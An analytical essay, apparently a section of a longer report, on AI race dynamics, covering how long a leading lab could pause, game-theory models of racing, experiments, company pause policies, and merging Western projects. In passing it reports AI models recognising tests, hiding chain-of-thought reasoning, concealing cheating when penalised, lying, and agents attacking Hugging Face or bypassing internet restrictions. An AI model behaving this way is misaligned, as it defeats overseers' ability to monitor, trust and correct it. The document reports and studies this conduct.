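With y = 3 in the same example, the lead is seven months, the pause is three and a half months, and the total time falls to 21.5 months. The leader now breaks even only if a late month is worth four early ones. With y = 6, the lead is back to four months and everyone has lost six months, whatever w is.

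A government alarmed by the leader's progress might push a follower to speed up, but the follower can also speed up without deciding to. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", comparing Chinese laboratories to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Drafting includes distillation, theft, imitation, and buying the same training data a few months later at a much lower price. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind the American frontier and would be 13 or 14 months behind without drafting.

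A faster leader gives its followers more to copy. In the earlier example of copying, the leader doubled its capability three times a year. If it doubles four times a year instead, it completes six doublings in month 18 rather than month 24. The follower gains more from copying when it is further behind, so it completes its own six doublings about three months sooner, provided it can keep copying after the leader stops. This raises the break-even value of w from 2 to about 4.

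Drafting helps a leader that slows down, for the same reason. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Suppose each month of the leader's pause delays the follower by half a month. A four-month lead then allows a pause of up to eight months, because the pause also delays the follower by four months. The delay is smaller if the leader has already released a model close to the dangerous level, since the follower can keep learning from it during the pause.

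The follower may also choose to hold back, because two rivals can both wait if each expects the other to. If the leader speeds up, it could therefore lose the follower's restraint as well as y months.

### Slowing the follower instead

A leader can also lengthen its lead without losing any early time, by delaying the follower. If the follower arrives z months later and the leader's date stays the same, the total time is T + f(G + z), which is more than before whenever f is above zero. In the example, delaying the follower by six months gives a pause of five months and a total of 29 months. That total is six months more than the leader would get by speeding up by six months, because the leader keeps all the early months.

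Much of the case for a bigger American lead is of this kind. Fist and colleagues recommend extending the US lead over China to buy more time for managing risks and to strengthen Washington's position in negotiations. In Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, the main task is to avoid wasting the advantage America and its allies already have. Amodei supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and protecting against theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Aschenbrenner wanted American laboratories to lock down their secrets because he thought their better algorithms might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, and that poor security would hand this advantage to China.

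It is less clear how many months such measures gain. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk notes that a company can hide a model's reasoning but not the code it writes for customers, and that Chinese laboratories seem to have relied on rivals' models most for coding. Delays also have drawbacks that the formula leaves out. A country without access to foreign chips has more reason to steal models or cut corners, and a leader that hides its models from rivals also hides them from outside alignment researchers.

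Chip restrictions on China also don't slow down rival American companies. These companies overtake one another so often that none of them can use the country's lead over China to pause for alignment work unless the others pause too.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States can slow its AI research without losing its lead because its real advantage is in computing power. It has about nine times as much as China, which he regards as a lead of several years, compared with a few months in research. If he is right, a pause that used up the research lead would leave most of the American advantage intact, and G understates how much the country can slow down. This is more reassuring about economic and military competition than about alignment, because if China reached the dangerous level first and was careless, it wouldn't help that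 America could have overtaken it a year later.

### What a late month is worth

w depends first on whether methods tested on weak systems still work on strong ones. If they don't, much of the early work is wasted and w is high. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, it wrote down much less. Testing a model and reading its reasoning are the two main ways to check whether it is safe, and both have become less reliable.

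The same results can also be a reason to think w is low. If a strong system recognises tests and hides its reasoning, researchers may learn less from five months with it than from five months with a weaker system that does neither. Amodei's gold mine is worth much only if the system behaves the same way when researchers aren't observing it.

Some early alignment work has carried over well to later models. Paul Christiano, who until this year was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He and his colleagues tested it in 2017 on video games and simulated robots, and five years later it helped make ChatGPT possible. In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI found that GPT-4o could catch a stronger model cheating by reading its chain of thought. They also found that penalizing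 the stronger model for thoughts about cheating could teach it to hide those thoughts and keep cheating. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describes much the same problem in today's models, which sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly. So researchers found a serious fault more than a year before Astra, in a far weaker system, and the bacteria comparison looks too pessimistic for models of 2025. But Christiano thinks none of the available fixes is reliable yet.

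Work on theory depends even less on having the newest system. Christiano's Alignment Research Center is developing a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely. For this work, an extra month in 2026 is probably about as useful as an extra month once AI reaches the dangerous level.

The second influence on w is how much alignment research AI systems can do. Carlsmith calls human alignment researchers "too scarce and slow" and puts much of his hope in automating the work. If the leader's system could replace thousands of good researchers during a pause, w might be ten or more. Even a leader that spent only a fifth of its lead could then gain by speeding up. AI's current abilities are some evidence that it could do such research. Fist and colleagues write that it regularly makes impressive breakthroughs in mathematics and is superhuman at many aspects of software development.

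Nobody can test whether a superintelligence will stay aligned the way a mathematician can check a proof or a programmer can run a program. Christiano thinks current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Such a model might write alignment research that impressed its reviewers but was wrong. People would have to check its work slowly, as they already do with Claude's code. By then the follower might have AI researchers too, and could use them to catch up while the leader paused.

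The last factor is how much a leader can speed up the work by adding people. In the earlier example, the speed-up removes six early months and adds three months of pausing. If 1,000 people do alignment research, but only the 200 at the leader can contribute once the important systems are secret, this replaces 6,000 person-months of early work with 600 person-months of later work. Each later person-month must then be worth ten early ones for the leader to break even. This is the same as w = 2 for a whole month of everyone's work, so a value of w that sounds modest may demand a great deal from the leader's researchers.

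The leader could give outsiders access, and Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators inside each company would be a small step towards that. The leader could also hire more researchers, but they would need time to learn how the systems work. Many experiments also have to be done in sequence, as when a team trains a model, finds a fault and trains it again, so doubling the staff for a five-month pause would not be equivalent to a ten-month pause with the original staff.

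### How much time would be enough

Adding up months makes sense only if a few more could change the outcome, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think they could not. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a problem like alignment would normally take a lot of trial and error to solve, but superintelligence leaves no room for error. The operators of the Chernobyl reactor had a disaster despite having safety manuals and a well-understood theory, and AI developers have neither. If that is right, 23, 26 and 29 months are all too short. A pause would help only if it lasted until people understood what they were building, and no plausible lead would be that long.

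Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is less absolute but also thinks a lead of months is too short. He expects that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the US lead over China. He doubts that developers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China, and to slow China down if the talks fail.

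Amodei is more hopeful. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it for alignment. A seven-month American lead would not provide even that much time by itself. If drafting meant that each month of an American pause delayed China by half a month, the pause could last fourteen months, which is within his range but would use up the whole lead. His hope therefore depends on slowing China, reaching an agreement with it, or both.

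A leader's pause can also delay dangerous capabilities by much less time than the pause lasts. Lifland's group estimates that delaying a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued. A rule that kept each improved model out of AI research for 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of that research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. Still, the arithmetic above counts a pause as time when progress towards the dangerous level stops, and a company can postpone a product without stopping much of that progress.

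Christiano would probably slow down now, until there is enough security, governance and risk management to brake hard later. The formula leaves out this use of early months. A developer that has spent them preparing is more likely to be able to stop, and to know what to do while it is stopped. Speeding up leaves less time to prepare, so it may shorten the pause that was supposed to justify it. In the example, a leader that speeds up by six months at w = 3 gains the equivalent of three early months if it still spends half its lead. If the rush leaves it able to spend only a quarter, the value of its time is 25.5, compared with 30 if it had not sped up.

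## Whether a leader slows down when it is ahead

A leader that is far enough ahead to pause may still prefer not to. The arithmetic of early and late months was based on the assumption that the leader would use half or a quarter of its lead to pause. Whether it pauses depends on what it would lose by waiting and what it expects its rival to do in the meantime.

### A race without a finish line

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. Their model has no patent to win and no last step. Each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum, which they call racing), and its capability A is the total of its past speeds. It earns money the whole time, at the rate

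exp(αA − βA′),

where A′ is the rival's capability. A firm's profits therefore rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms gain if they advance together. A discount rate, r, makes later profits worth less than earlier ones.

A safety threshold represents the state of alignment research and of society's preparations. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the frontier, meaning the more capable firm's position, is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard, or rate of disaster, rises (or at least never falls) as the frontier gets further from the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Pausing doesn't immediately make a leader above the threshold safe, because its existing system stays dangerous until the threshold catches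 up.

The firms can avoid all risk by pacing, which here means advancing along the threshold at speed g. Suppose for simplicity that the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold. If both firms pace, each one's profits grow at the rate g(α − β). If both race, profits grow at the rate α − β, an increase of (1 − g)(α − β), but the firms face the hazard λ. If λ is smaller than this increase in growth, pacing can't last, because either firm could break away and do at least as well as if both had raced from the start.

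Now suppose that the rival will race no matter what. The rival's progress hurts the leader whether the leader slows down or not, so the leader compares only its own extra growth, (1 − g)α, with the hazard. This is a higher bar, since slowing down no longer buys any restraint from the other side. The two cutoffs give three regimes:

| Hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
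| Between the cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not a race in which both always go at full speed |

"Can last" means neither firm would gain by changing its own behaviour. When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh instead use an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally profitable.

In the worked example, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so either racing or pacing can last. Two level firms on the threshold would each get 0.4 times their starting rate of profit if both paced and 0.345 times if both raced. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone.

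In the example, the leader starts on the threshold with a capability of 0.2, and the follower starts with 0.1. If the leader slows to the pace of the threshold and the follower keeps going at full speed, the follower draws level after 0.2 units of time. The value of slowing down depends on what the follower does next. If the follower keeps racing and the leader starts racing again once they are level, the leader gets 0.3396, which is 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing all along. It has avoided danger for a short while but lost its lead. If both firms instead keep to the threshold's pace once they are level, the leader gets about 0.370, which is 7 per cent more than it would get by racing. A leader that is willing to slow down may therefore keep racing because it doubts that the follower will slow down too.

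Faster safety research helps even if it doesn't make any existing system safer. With a constant hazard of 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper cutoff from 1 to 0.8, and permanent racing is no longer stable. The firms give up less by pacing because the pace is faster. Greater danger also favours pacing, and so does greater patience when danger grows with distance. But if the hazard is proportional to distance, racing can remain stable for some levels of danger even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

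### Why a longer lead may not help

The follower never quits in this model, because development costs it nothing, it adds no danger while it is behind, and it earns more as it improves. If the leader also races, competition is futile in the sense that the follower can't catch up, since both have the same top speed. But the follower would still be worse off if it stopped. It also has a reason to hurry if the leader might slow down, since the leader is more willing to wait for a rival that is close behind.

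A longer lead can make the leader in this model less willing to slow down. When the leader slows down, it is waiting for the follower to draw level so that the two can pace together, and a wider gap means a longer wait and a bigger commercial advantage to give up. In the example, once the gap exceeds about 0.29, slowing down at once is worth less to the leader than racing for ever, even if the follower would pace after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that widening the gap never makes a leader pause if it would otherwise race. Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold paces however far ahead it is, so a longer lead makes no difference there.

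Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that a leader takes more precautions as its lead grows, until the lead reaches e. Only the final result matters in their race, so a team that is sure to win can use the rest of its lead for safety without losing anything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader earns money for as long as it stays ahead. AI companies that live on subscriptions and investment look more like the firms in that model, but a company that expected to build superintelligence within months and need no customers afterwards would look more like Armstrong's teams.

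In the model, a leader that has gone too far above the safety threshold won't pause, even if it would have done so earlier, because it would have to wait a long time for safety to catch up and would risk disaster the whole time. A leader that is only moderately above the threshold may go further before it stops. In another of the paper's examples, with g = 0.9, the effective hazard is 0.2018 and the upper cutoff is 0.2, so permanent racing is not stable. The leader still does best by racing for a little longer, pausing until its rival and the threshold have caught up, and then pacing. So people who want a leader to slow down would do better to ask before it passes the threshold than after.

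These firms count a disaster only as lost profit. People who also cared about everyone else's losses would slow down more readily. Safety in the model also advances at speed g whether the firms pause or not, which leaves out the main purpose of a pause. A real leader could move its researchers and computers to alignment work while it waited, which would shorten the wait. On the other hand, both firms in the model know exactly where the threshold is and how the hazard rises, while a real company under commercial pressure can persuade itself that the threshold is further off than it is.

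### Hidden models and broken promises

So far each firm has seen what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop a system internally and deploy it after a lag of L, during which neither the rival nor the market sees it. A firm that has promised to pace can secretly go back to full speed, and by the time its rival notices, it has gained (1 − g)L in capability. The rival can then start racing too, but it can't go faster than the firm that cheated, so it never makes up the difference.

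With the same numbers as before and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.4 to each firm. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, and its value rises towards 0.417 as the rival takes longer to notice. The two are equal when this lag, L, is about 0.61, and pacing breaks down if the lag is any longer. If the hazard is only 0.6, the longest lag that pacing can survive falls to about 0.09, so under moderate danger pacing lasts only if firms notice cheating very quickly. If the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because each firm has its own reason not to race.

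The time units in the model don't correspond to months, so we can't use it to judge whether the few months for which laboratories often keep their best AI models to themselves are too long. But in the model, hiding AI models hurts the leader as well as everyone else, because a leader that can't show it is pacing will find it hard to get a rival to pace with it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as staff from METR, could shorten or remove the lag. Tan worried that monitoring might make a follower rush if it showed that the leader was about to finish. That can't happen in a race without a finish line, but it could if both sides expected the first superintelligence to decide the outcome.

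### States that must race or stop

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a simpler choice, in which each of two states decides once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. A state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its system is safe. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W. If the winner loses control, both states lose C. The leader's chance of winning rises with its lead in capability, Δ.

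The formulas in the paper's appendix give the smallest C at which each state would pause. The table uses one of the cases that Roussel and colleagues plot, in which the loser gets nothing (W = 1) and technological uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1).

| Lead (Δ) | Leader, if follower pauses | Leader, if follower races | Follower, if leader pauses | Follower, if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
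| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

As the lead grows, the leader becomes more willing to pause, and the follower becomes less willing because it has little chance of winning unless it races. A leader that is far ahead will probably win even if it takes every precaution, so it has little reason to accept a 15 per cent risk.

Suppose both states think that losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good, so C = 2. If they are level, each will pause as long as it trusts the other to do so. If one is ahead by 0.1, the follower races whatever the leader does, so the leader races too. With a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses even though the follower still races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The follower then wins about 38 per cent of the time, and the overall risk of losing control is about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both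 race. A small lead can therefore be worse than none. A larger lead is better than a small one, but still worse than being level if the states trust each other. If C is 5, both states pause with a lead of 0.1.

The leader is willing to pause here partly because it chooses only once, so its lead doesn't shrink while it waits. Roussel and colleagues recognise that a race with many moves would be more realistic. In such a race, they expect a state to pause until it would gain more from beating its rival than from further safety work. That point may come soon if the rival is catching up.

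The paper also argues that a moratorium may be closer than people think, because concern about AI is rising. It cites expert statements, opinion polls, and the summits and safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. None of this measures how large C is in the minds of the people who would decide, and a government can open a safety institute without being willing to lose a race. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. That is a reason to scrutinize the paper's optimism about the politics, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

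### People who get ahead in an experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they are ahead. They paired online volunteers, who played as two companies developing a technology. In every round each player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid 1.4 units more. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, but could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

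Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful with a maximum of 90 per cent than with one of 60 per cent. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players were about equally unsafe at 60 and 90 per cent. The researchers added the treatment with a maximum of 10 per cent after the first results surprised them.

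The clearest other pattern in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants was that people copied each other. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had chosen it in the previous round as when both players had chosen safely.

The evidence on leaders is weaker. In the fullest regression, the coefficient on being one step ahead is −0.296 (p = 0.048), which means that each step reduces the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 per cent. If the regression leaves out what the player did in the first round, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). Both figures apply only when the two players have just chosen safely. Adding the interaction terms from the fullest regression gives the other cases:

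| Previous round | Coefficient on one step ahead | Change in odds of an unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.296 | −26% |
| Only the opponent unsafe | −0.078 | −8% |
| Only the player unsafe | +0.170 | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +0.205 | +23% |

These sums are rough, since the estimates have standard errors of about 0.15 to 0.21, but they suggest that leaders slow down after a safe round and not after an unsafe one of their own. A regression without interactions even gives a weakly positive coefficient for being ahead (+0.106). The paper's title therefore overstates its results. The researchers chose these comparisons after seeing that their planned ones had failed, so a p-value of 0.048 is weak evidence.

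The rules of the game could also produce the same pattern in players who did not fear falling behind, because only the winner, or both players in a tie, can suffer a setback. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, each unsafe choice gains a player 1.4 units. It adds 10 percentage points to the risk of losing everything for a player who is certain to win, but adds no risk for one who is certain to lose. In an AI race, by contrast, a reckless follower could cause a disaster that harms everyone, including itself.

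### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 per cent. The human average was 56 per cent, but individual people varied much more than copies of any one model.

The models did not all respond to being ahead in the same way. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20 per cent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 per cent when it was last, which resembles the human pattern after safe rounds. When the prompt described its company's executive as keen on risk, it made unsafe choices more often in the lead (63 per cent) than in last place (50 per cent). GPT-5.4-nano hardly responded to its position. When the prompt did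 not describe the executive this way, it chose unsafe development 84 per cent of the time in the lead and 87 per cent in last place.

Pham and colleagues doubt that the reversal means leading made GPT-5-nano reckless. Unsafe choices move a player forward faster, so players who take many risks tend to end up in front. The same problem affects any attempt to infer how a lead changes behavior by watching whoever is ahead, including in the human experiment and the AI industry. If one laboratory were two years ahead, it might have got there by taking fewer precautions. It would have the most room to slow down but might be among the least inclined to do so.

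Language models may also follow the game poorly. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. Its answers in later rounds may therefore have had little to do with whether it was ahead. Changing the labels also affected its play, although the rules stayed the same.

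We can't infer from either version of the game how often a real laboratory would pause. The players can't stop, since even the safe choice moves them forward, and they can't negotiate or hire more safety researchers. They also know the exact size of their lead and of the risk, which laboratories don't. A laboratory's decision also involves boards, investors, staff who might resign, and governments that might step in. The experiments are most useful for testing the belief that getting ahead by itself makes people careful, and they give it little support. The finding that players respond to a rival's last move is better supported, and it fits Fudenberg and Koh's middle regime, where each firm's restraint depends on the other's.

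### What the companies have done

Anthropic's policy links pausing to having a lead. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that when the company first adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise did not depend on competitors' actions. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which the company kept when it revised the policy in July.

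Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise Anthropic dropped, to pause dangerous AI development, was less firm than many people thought. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He accepts that the company had let people believe it was binding itself.

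A company that promises to pause only when it has a significant lead will rarely have to. The leader on Epoch AI's index has changed about every seven weeks, and rivals hide their best systems, so a company that would rather not pause can nearly always doubt that it is far enough ahead. Anthropic's condition also specifies when the company won't pause, without committing it to pause whenever it leads.

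In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that are level with each other and near the safety threshold are the best placed to slow down together, because neither has a lead to lose. A commitment to slow down that depends on having a lead would not help them. Each firm would need to promise to slow down if the other does, and they would need some way to check that the other has slowed down.

The laboratories paused some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026, when none of them had a large lead. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills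 and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, and any testing or use that gave them access to tools.

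A leader therefore doesn't need a big lead to pause. Kaplan's argument implies that companies this close together would carry on, but they paused. One explanation is that each company was now at risk of harm that would fall mainly on itself, rather than only of a larger disaster that its rivals would share. A company whose agents break into somebody else's computers faces lawsuits, lost customers and angry governments. Pausing may then be the profitable choice whatever its rivals do, as it is above Fudenberg and Koh's upper cutoff. The August pauses also carried little competitive risk. Two weeks is less than a third of the time a typical leader stays on top, the companies stopped only part of their work, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back at about the same time, so neither had much chance to gain on the other.

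All of these pauses followed incidents. A company that used its lead as Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith hope would have to stop for months before any disaster had happened, while its investors watched a rival catch up. No company has faced that choice. OpenAI's year-long lead with GPT-4 is the longest on record, but if Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, OpenAI had little reason to use that lead to pause.

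## Whether merging projects reduces racing and theft

The main practical argument for merging the Western AGI projects into one is that a company that won't slow down with a rival close behind might do so if it had no rivals. Supporters add that a single project would be easier to protect from theft. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined both claims in Forethought's note on a single Western project, published in December 2024 and updated in March 2025. They think a merger would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. They can't tell whether it would make racing with China or the risk of theft better or worse. Overall, they think a merger is probably a bad idea because they worry about concentrated power.

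Forethought uses "merger" to mean either combining all the existing projects or shutting down every project except the leader. Both would need a great deal of help from the US government and might amount to nationalisation. In a footnote, Forethought treats "Western" as roughly "American", because most of Google DeepMind's data centres are in the United States and AGI may arrive too soon for a serious developer to appear outside the US and China.

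### Racing between Western companies

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, fewer teams usually means less risk, but the model assumes a team without rivals takes every precaution. Forethought points out that teams inside one project can still race. Two groups with different ideas for the next system may compete for the same chips, and the group that reports good results first will probably get them. But the head of the project can order both groups to stop, which nobody can do to two companies, and the group that loses doesn't go bankrupt. Several commenters on Forethought's note saw this as an advantage. One argued that a single project is easier to pause because fewer people have to agree. Another thought its researchers could follow up early signs of scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims, before they built anything stronger.

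Regulation might achieve much of this without a merger. Hadshar suggested mandatory tests, transparency and security rules, extra requirements for training runs above a certain size, and perhaps licences for the riskiest systems. Aaron Scher, a researcher who wrote some of the most detailed objections, replied that rules strict enough to work would put one authority in charge of who may train what, so they would already be a form of centralisation. The disagreement is partly about wording, since Davidson used "centralisation" only for an arrangement in which one organisation does all the pretraining. Five licensed companies would still be five projects, but a regulator that could refuse them permission to train would control how fast they raced.

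The United States had no such regulator at the end of 2026, only the voluntary September accord and a task force without legal powers. The realistic alternative to a merger is therefore a group of lightly regulated companies, which makes merging look better than it did in Forethought's comparison. Hadshar and Davidson listed ineffective regulation as one way their conclusion could be wrong. They also observed that a good single project and good regulation of several projects both depend on a competent government. A government that can't pass safety rules for five companies may not run a careful project either.

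### Whether competition rewards safety

A merger would also remove whatever pressure companies feel to be safer than their competitors. Forethought calls this a race to the top, in which companies can look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

Davidson thought one responsible company could change the whole industry. It might find and share an alignment method that works on very capable systems, show experimentally that ordinary training produces power-seeking AI, or develop safety practices that rivals could afford to copy. He expected that strong evidence of scheming would make every project check for it, and that closing all but one of the top five laboratories would make such evidence less likely to appear. Scher estimated that, if they happened, these three achievements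 would have a 75, 30 and 20 per cent chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe. But he had seen no race to the top during 2024. Companies published research that was mostly of little use in products, kept the valuable parts secret, and wrote weak safety policies or none.

They also disagreed about how much customers would favor a safer AI. Scher compared it to a product from a company with a good environmental record, which sells only slightly better as a result. Davidson answered that customers have a selfish reason to prefer an AI that does what they ask.

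When Scher and Davidson returned to the question in 2025, new evidence had made Scher more pessimistic. Several companies had released models that lied blatantly, and many customers, including Scher, had switched to them because they were more capable. OpenAI had, though, withdrawn a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. Scher expected companies to fix faults that people notice every day, but a system that behaves well in ordinary use and badly when it matters would give customers nothing to complain about until it was too late. Davidson agreed that the evidence pointed this way, and other conversations had made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

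The events of 2026 fit parts of both views. In February, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, citing its competitors. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. More than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed a letter calling on the industry to pace itself, according to the Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). Amodei's essay followed, and within days Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed it. The developers who then went to the White House agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories.

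Davidson predicted roughly this response to alarming evidence. Rivals copied a safety measure within weeks, and none of them wanted to be the company that refused. But the evidence came from an accident, and the companies mostly made promises, while the public was angry and the president was watching. The episode doesn't show that safer companies win more customers. According to Townhall, Mark Zuckerberg pledged that Meta would use most of its computing power to serve people and not for AI that improves itself. That may well be safer, but serving people is also what customers pay for. Competition seems to reward safety for a while after a visible failure, but the evidence that it does so in quieter periods is weak.

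### Whether a merger would widen the lead over China

Ending the race between American companies would be worth much less if the race with China got worse. Forethought thinks a merger could ease that race by lengthening the American lead. A longer lead is most likely to ease the race if the winner takes nearly everything and both governments act rationally and know how large the lead is.

The obvious way to widen the lead is to pool computing power. Suppose three equal companies merge, giving the new project three times the computing power each had alone. By the estimates given earlier, algorithmic efficiency rises three- to tenfold a year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an older projection, estimates that the leading company's costs will grow about threefold a year through 2027. If computing power grows at the same rate, the two trends together multiply a project's resources for training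 by 9 to 30 each year. A sudden tripling then equals about four to six months of growth. That is a large addition to a lead of six or seven months over China, but it happens only once. Afterwards the merged project grows no faster than the separate companies would have.

A government could also add money. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* starts from US spending on NASA at the peak of the Apollo programme, which was 0.8 per cent of GDP, equivalent to about $244 billion a year today. Three years of spending at that level could pay for a training run thousands of times larger than GPT-4's, about two years ahead of schedule. The gain is smaller if private investors would have spent much of the money anyway. A government could also divide the same money among several companies, so the estimate supports subsidies more than a merger.

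#### Bureaucracy and lost ideas

A merged project might waste its extra resources. One commenter on Forethought's note listed small decisions that determine how fast a laboratory moves, such as whom to hire, which experiments to run first and how to fix a failed training run. A badly managed project could easily be slower than a well-managed one with a tenth of the budget. Merging would also make the country depend on one management team, instead of benefiting from whichever of several companies is managed best.

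John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, went further and predicted that a merger would slow progress massively. His example was nuclear fusion. In the 1960s many groups were trying different designs and learning quickly. Then, in his account, a faction that wanted one very large machine, called a tokamak, won most of the government money for about half a century, and research on the alternatives nearly stopped. Another commenter thought fusion was held back because the magnets, materials and electronics it needed didn't exist yet, and that this difficulty led to centralisation. A third replied that about half of today's fusion companies use other designs from the 1960s, which suggests that the large project had neglected some worthwhile ideas.

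The Manhattan Project doesn't prove the opposite. Wentworth replied to that example that almost nobody in the West had been working on a bomb before, so the project replaced very little. AI already has several well-funded companies, and a merged project would have to outperform them. Fusion seems the closer comparison if AGI still needs new ideas, but one large project loses less if AGI mainly needs more chips.

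People who want more time for alignment work might welcome a slow bureaucracy. Davidson called that position reasonable but didn't share it, because a project that is bad at building AI may also be bad at deciding which safety work matters. Slowing down also shortens America's lead. Suppose America would have led China by seven months and would spend half of any lead on a pause. If a merger delays America by three months and China's timeline doesn't change, the total time for alignment work rises by a month and a half, but the pause near the dangerous level shrinks from three and a half months to two.

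#### China's reply

Hadshar and Davidson expect that an American merger would lead China to speed up, possibly with a merger of its own. One commenter asked why China would respond to a change in organisation when it could already see what American systems could do. Davidson replied that if the United States put everything it had into a single AGI project, China would have more reason to believe that AGI was decisive and that the United States meant to dominate.

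Pooling could also help China more than the United States if China's computing power is more scattered. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much in total. If three equal companies shared the American total and six equal companies shared China's, the largest American project would have eighteen times as much computing power as the largest Chinese one. If both countries merged everything, the ratio would fall to nine. These numbers of companies are invented, but a country loses some of its advantage whenever its merger provokes one in a country with more projects to combine. Forethought also mentions that China might try to slow the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan.

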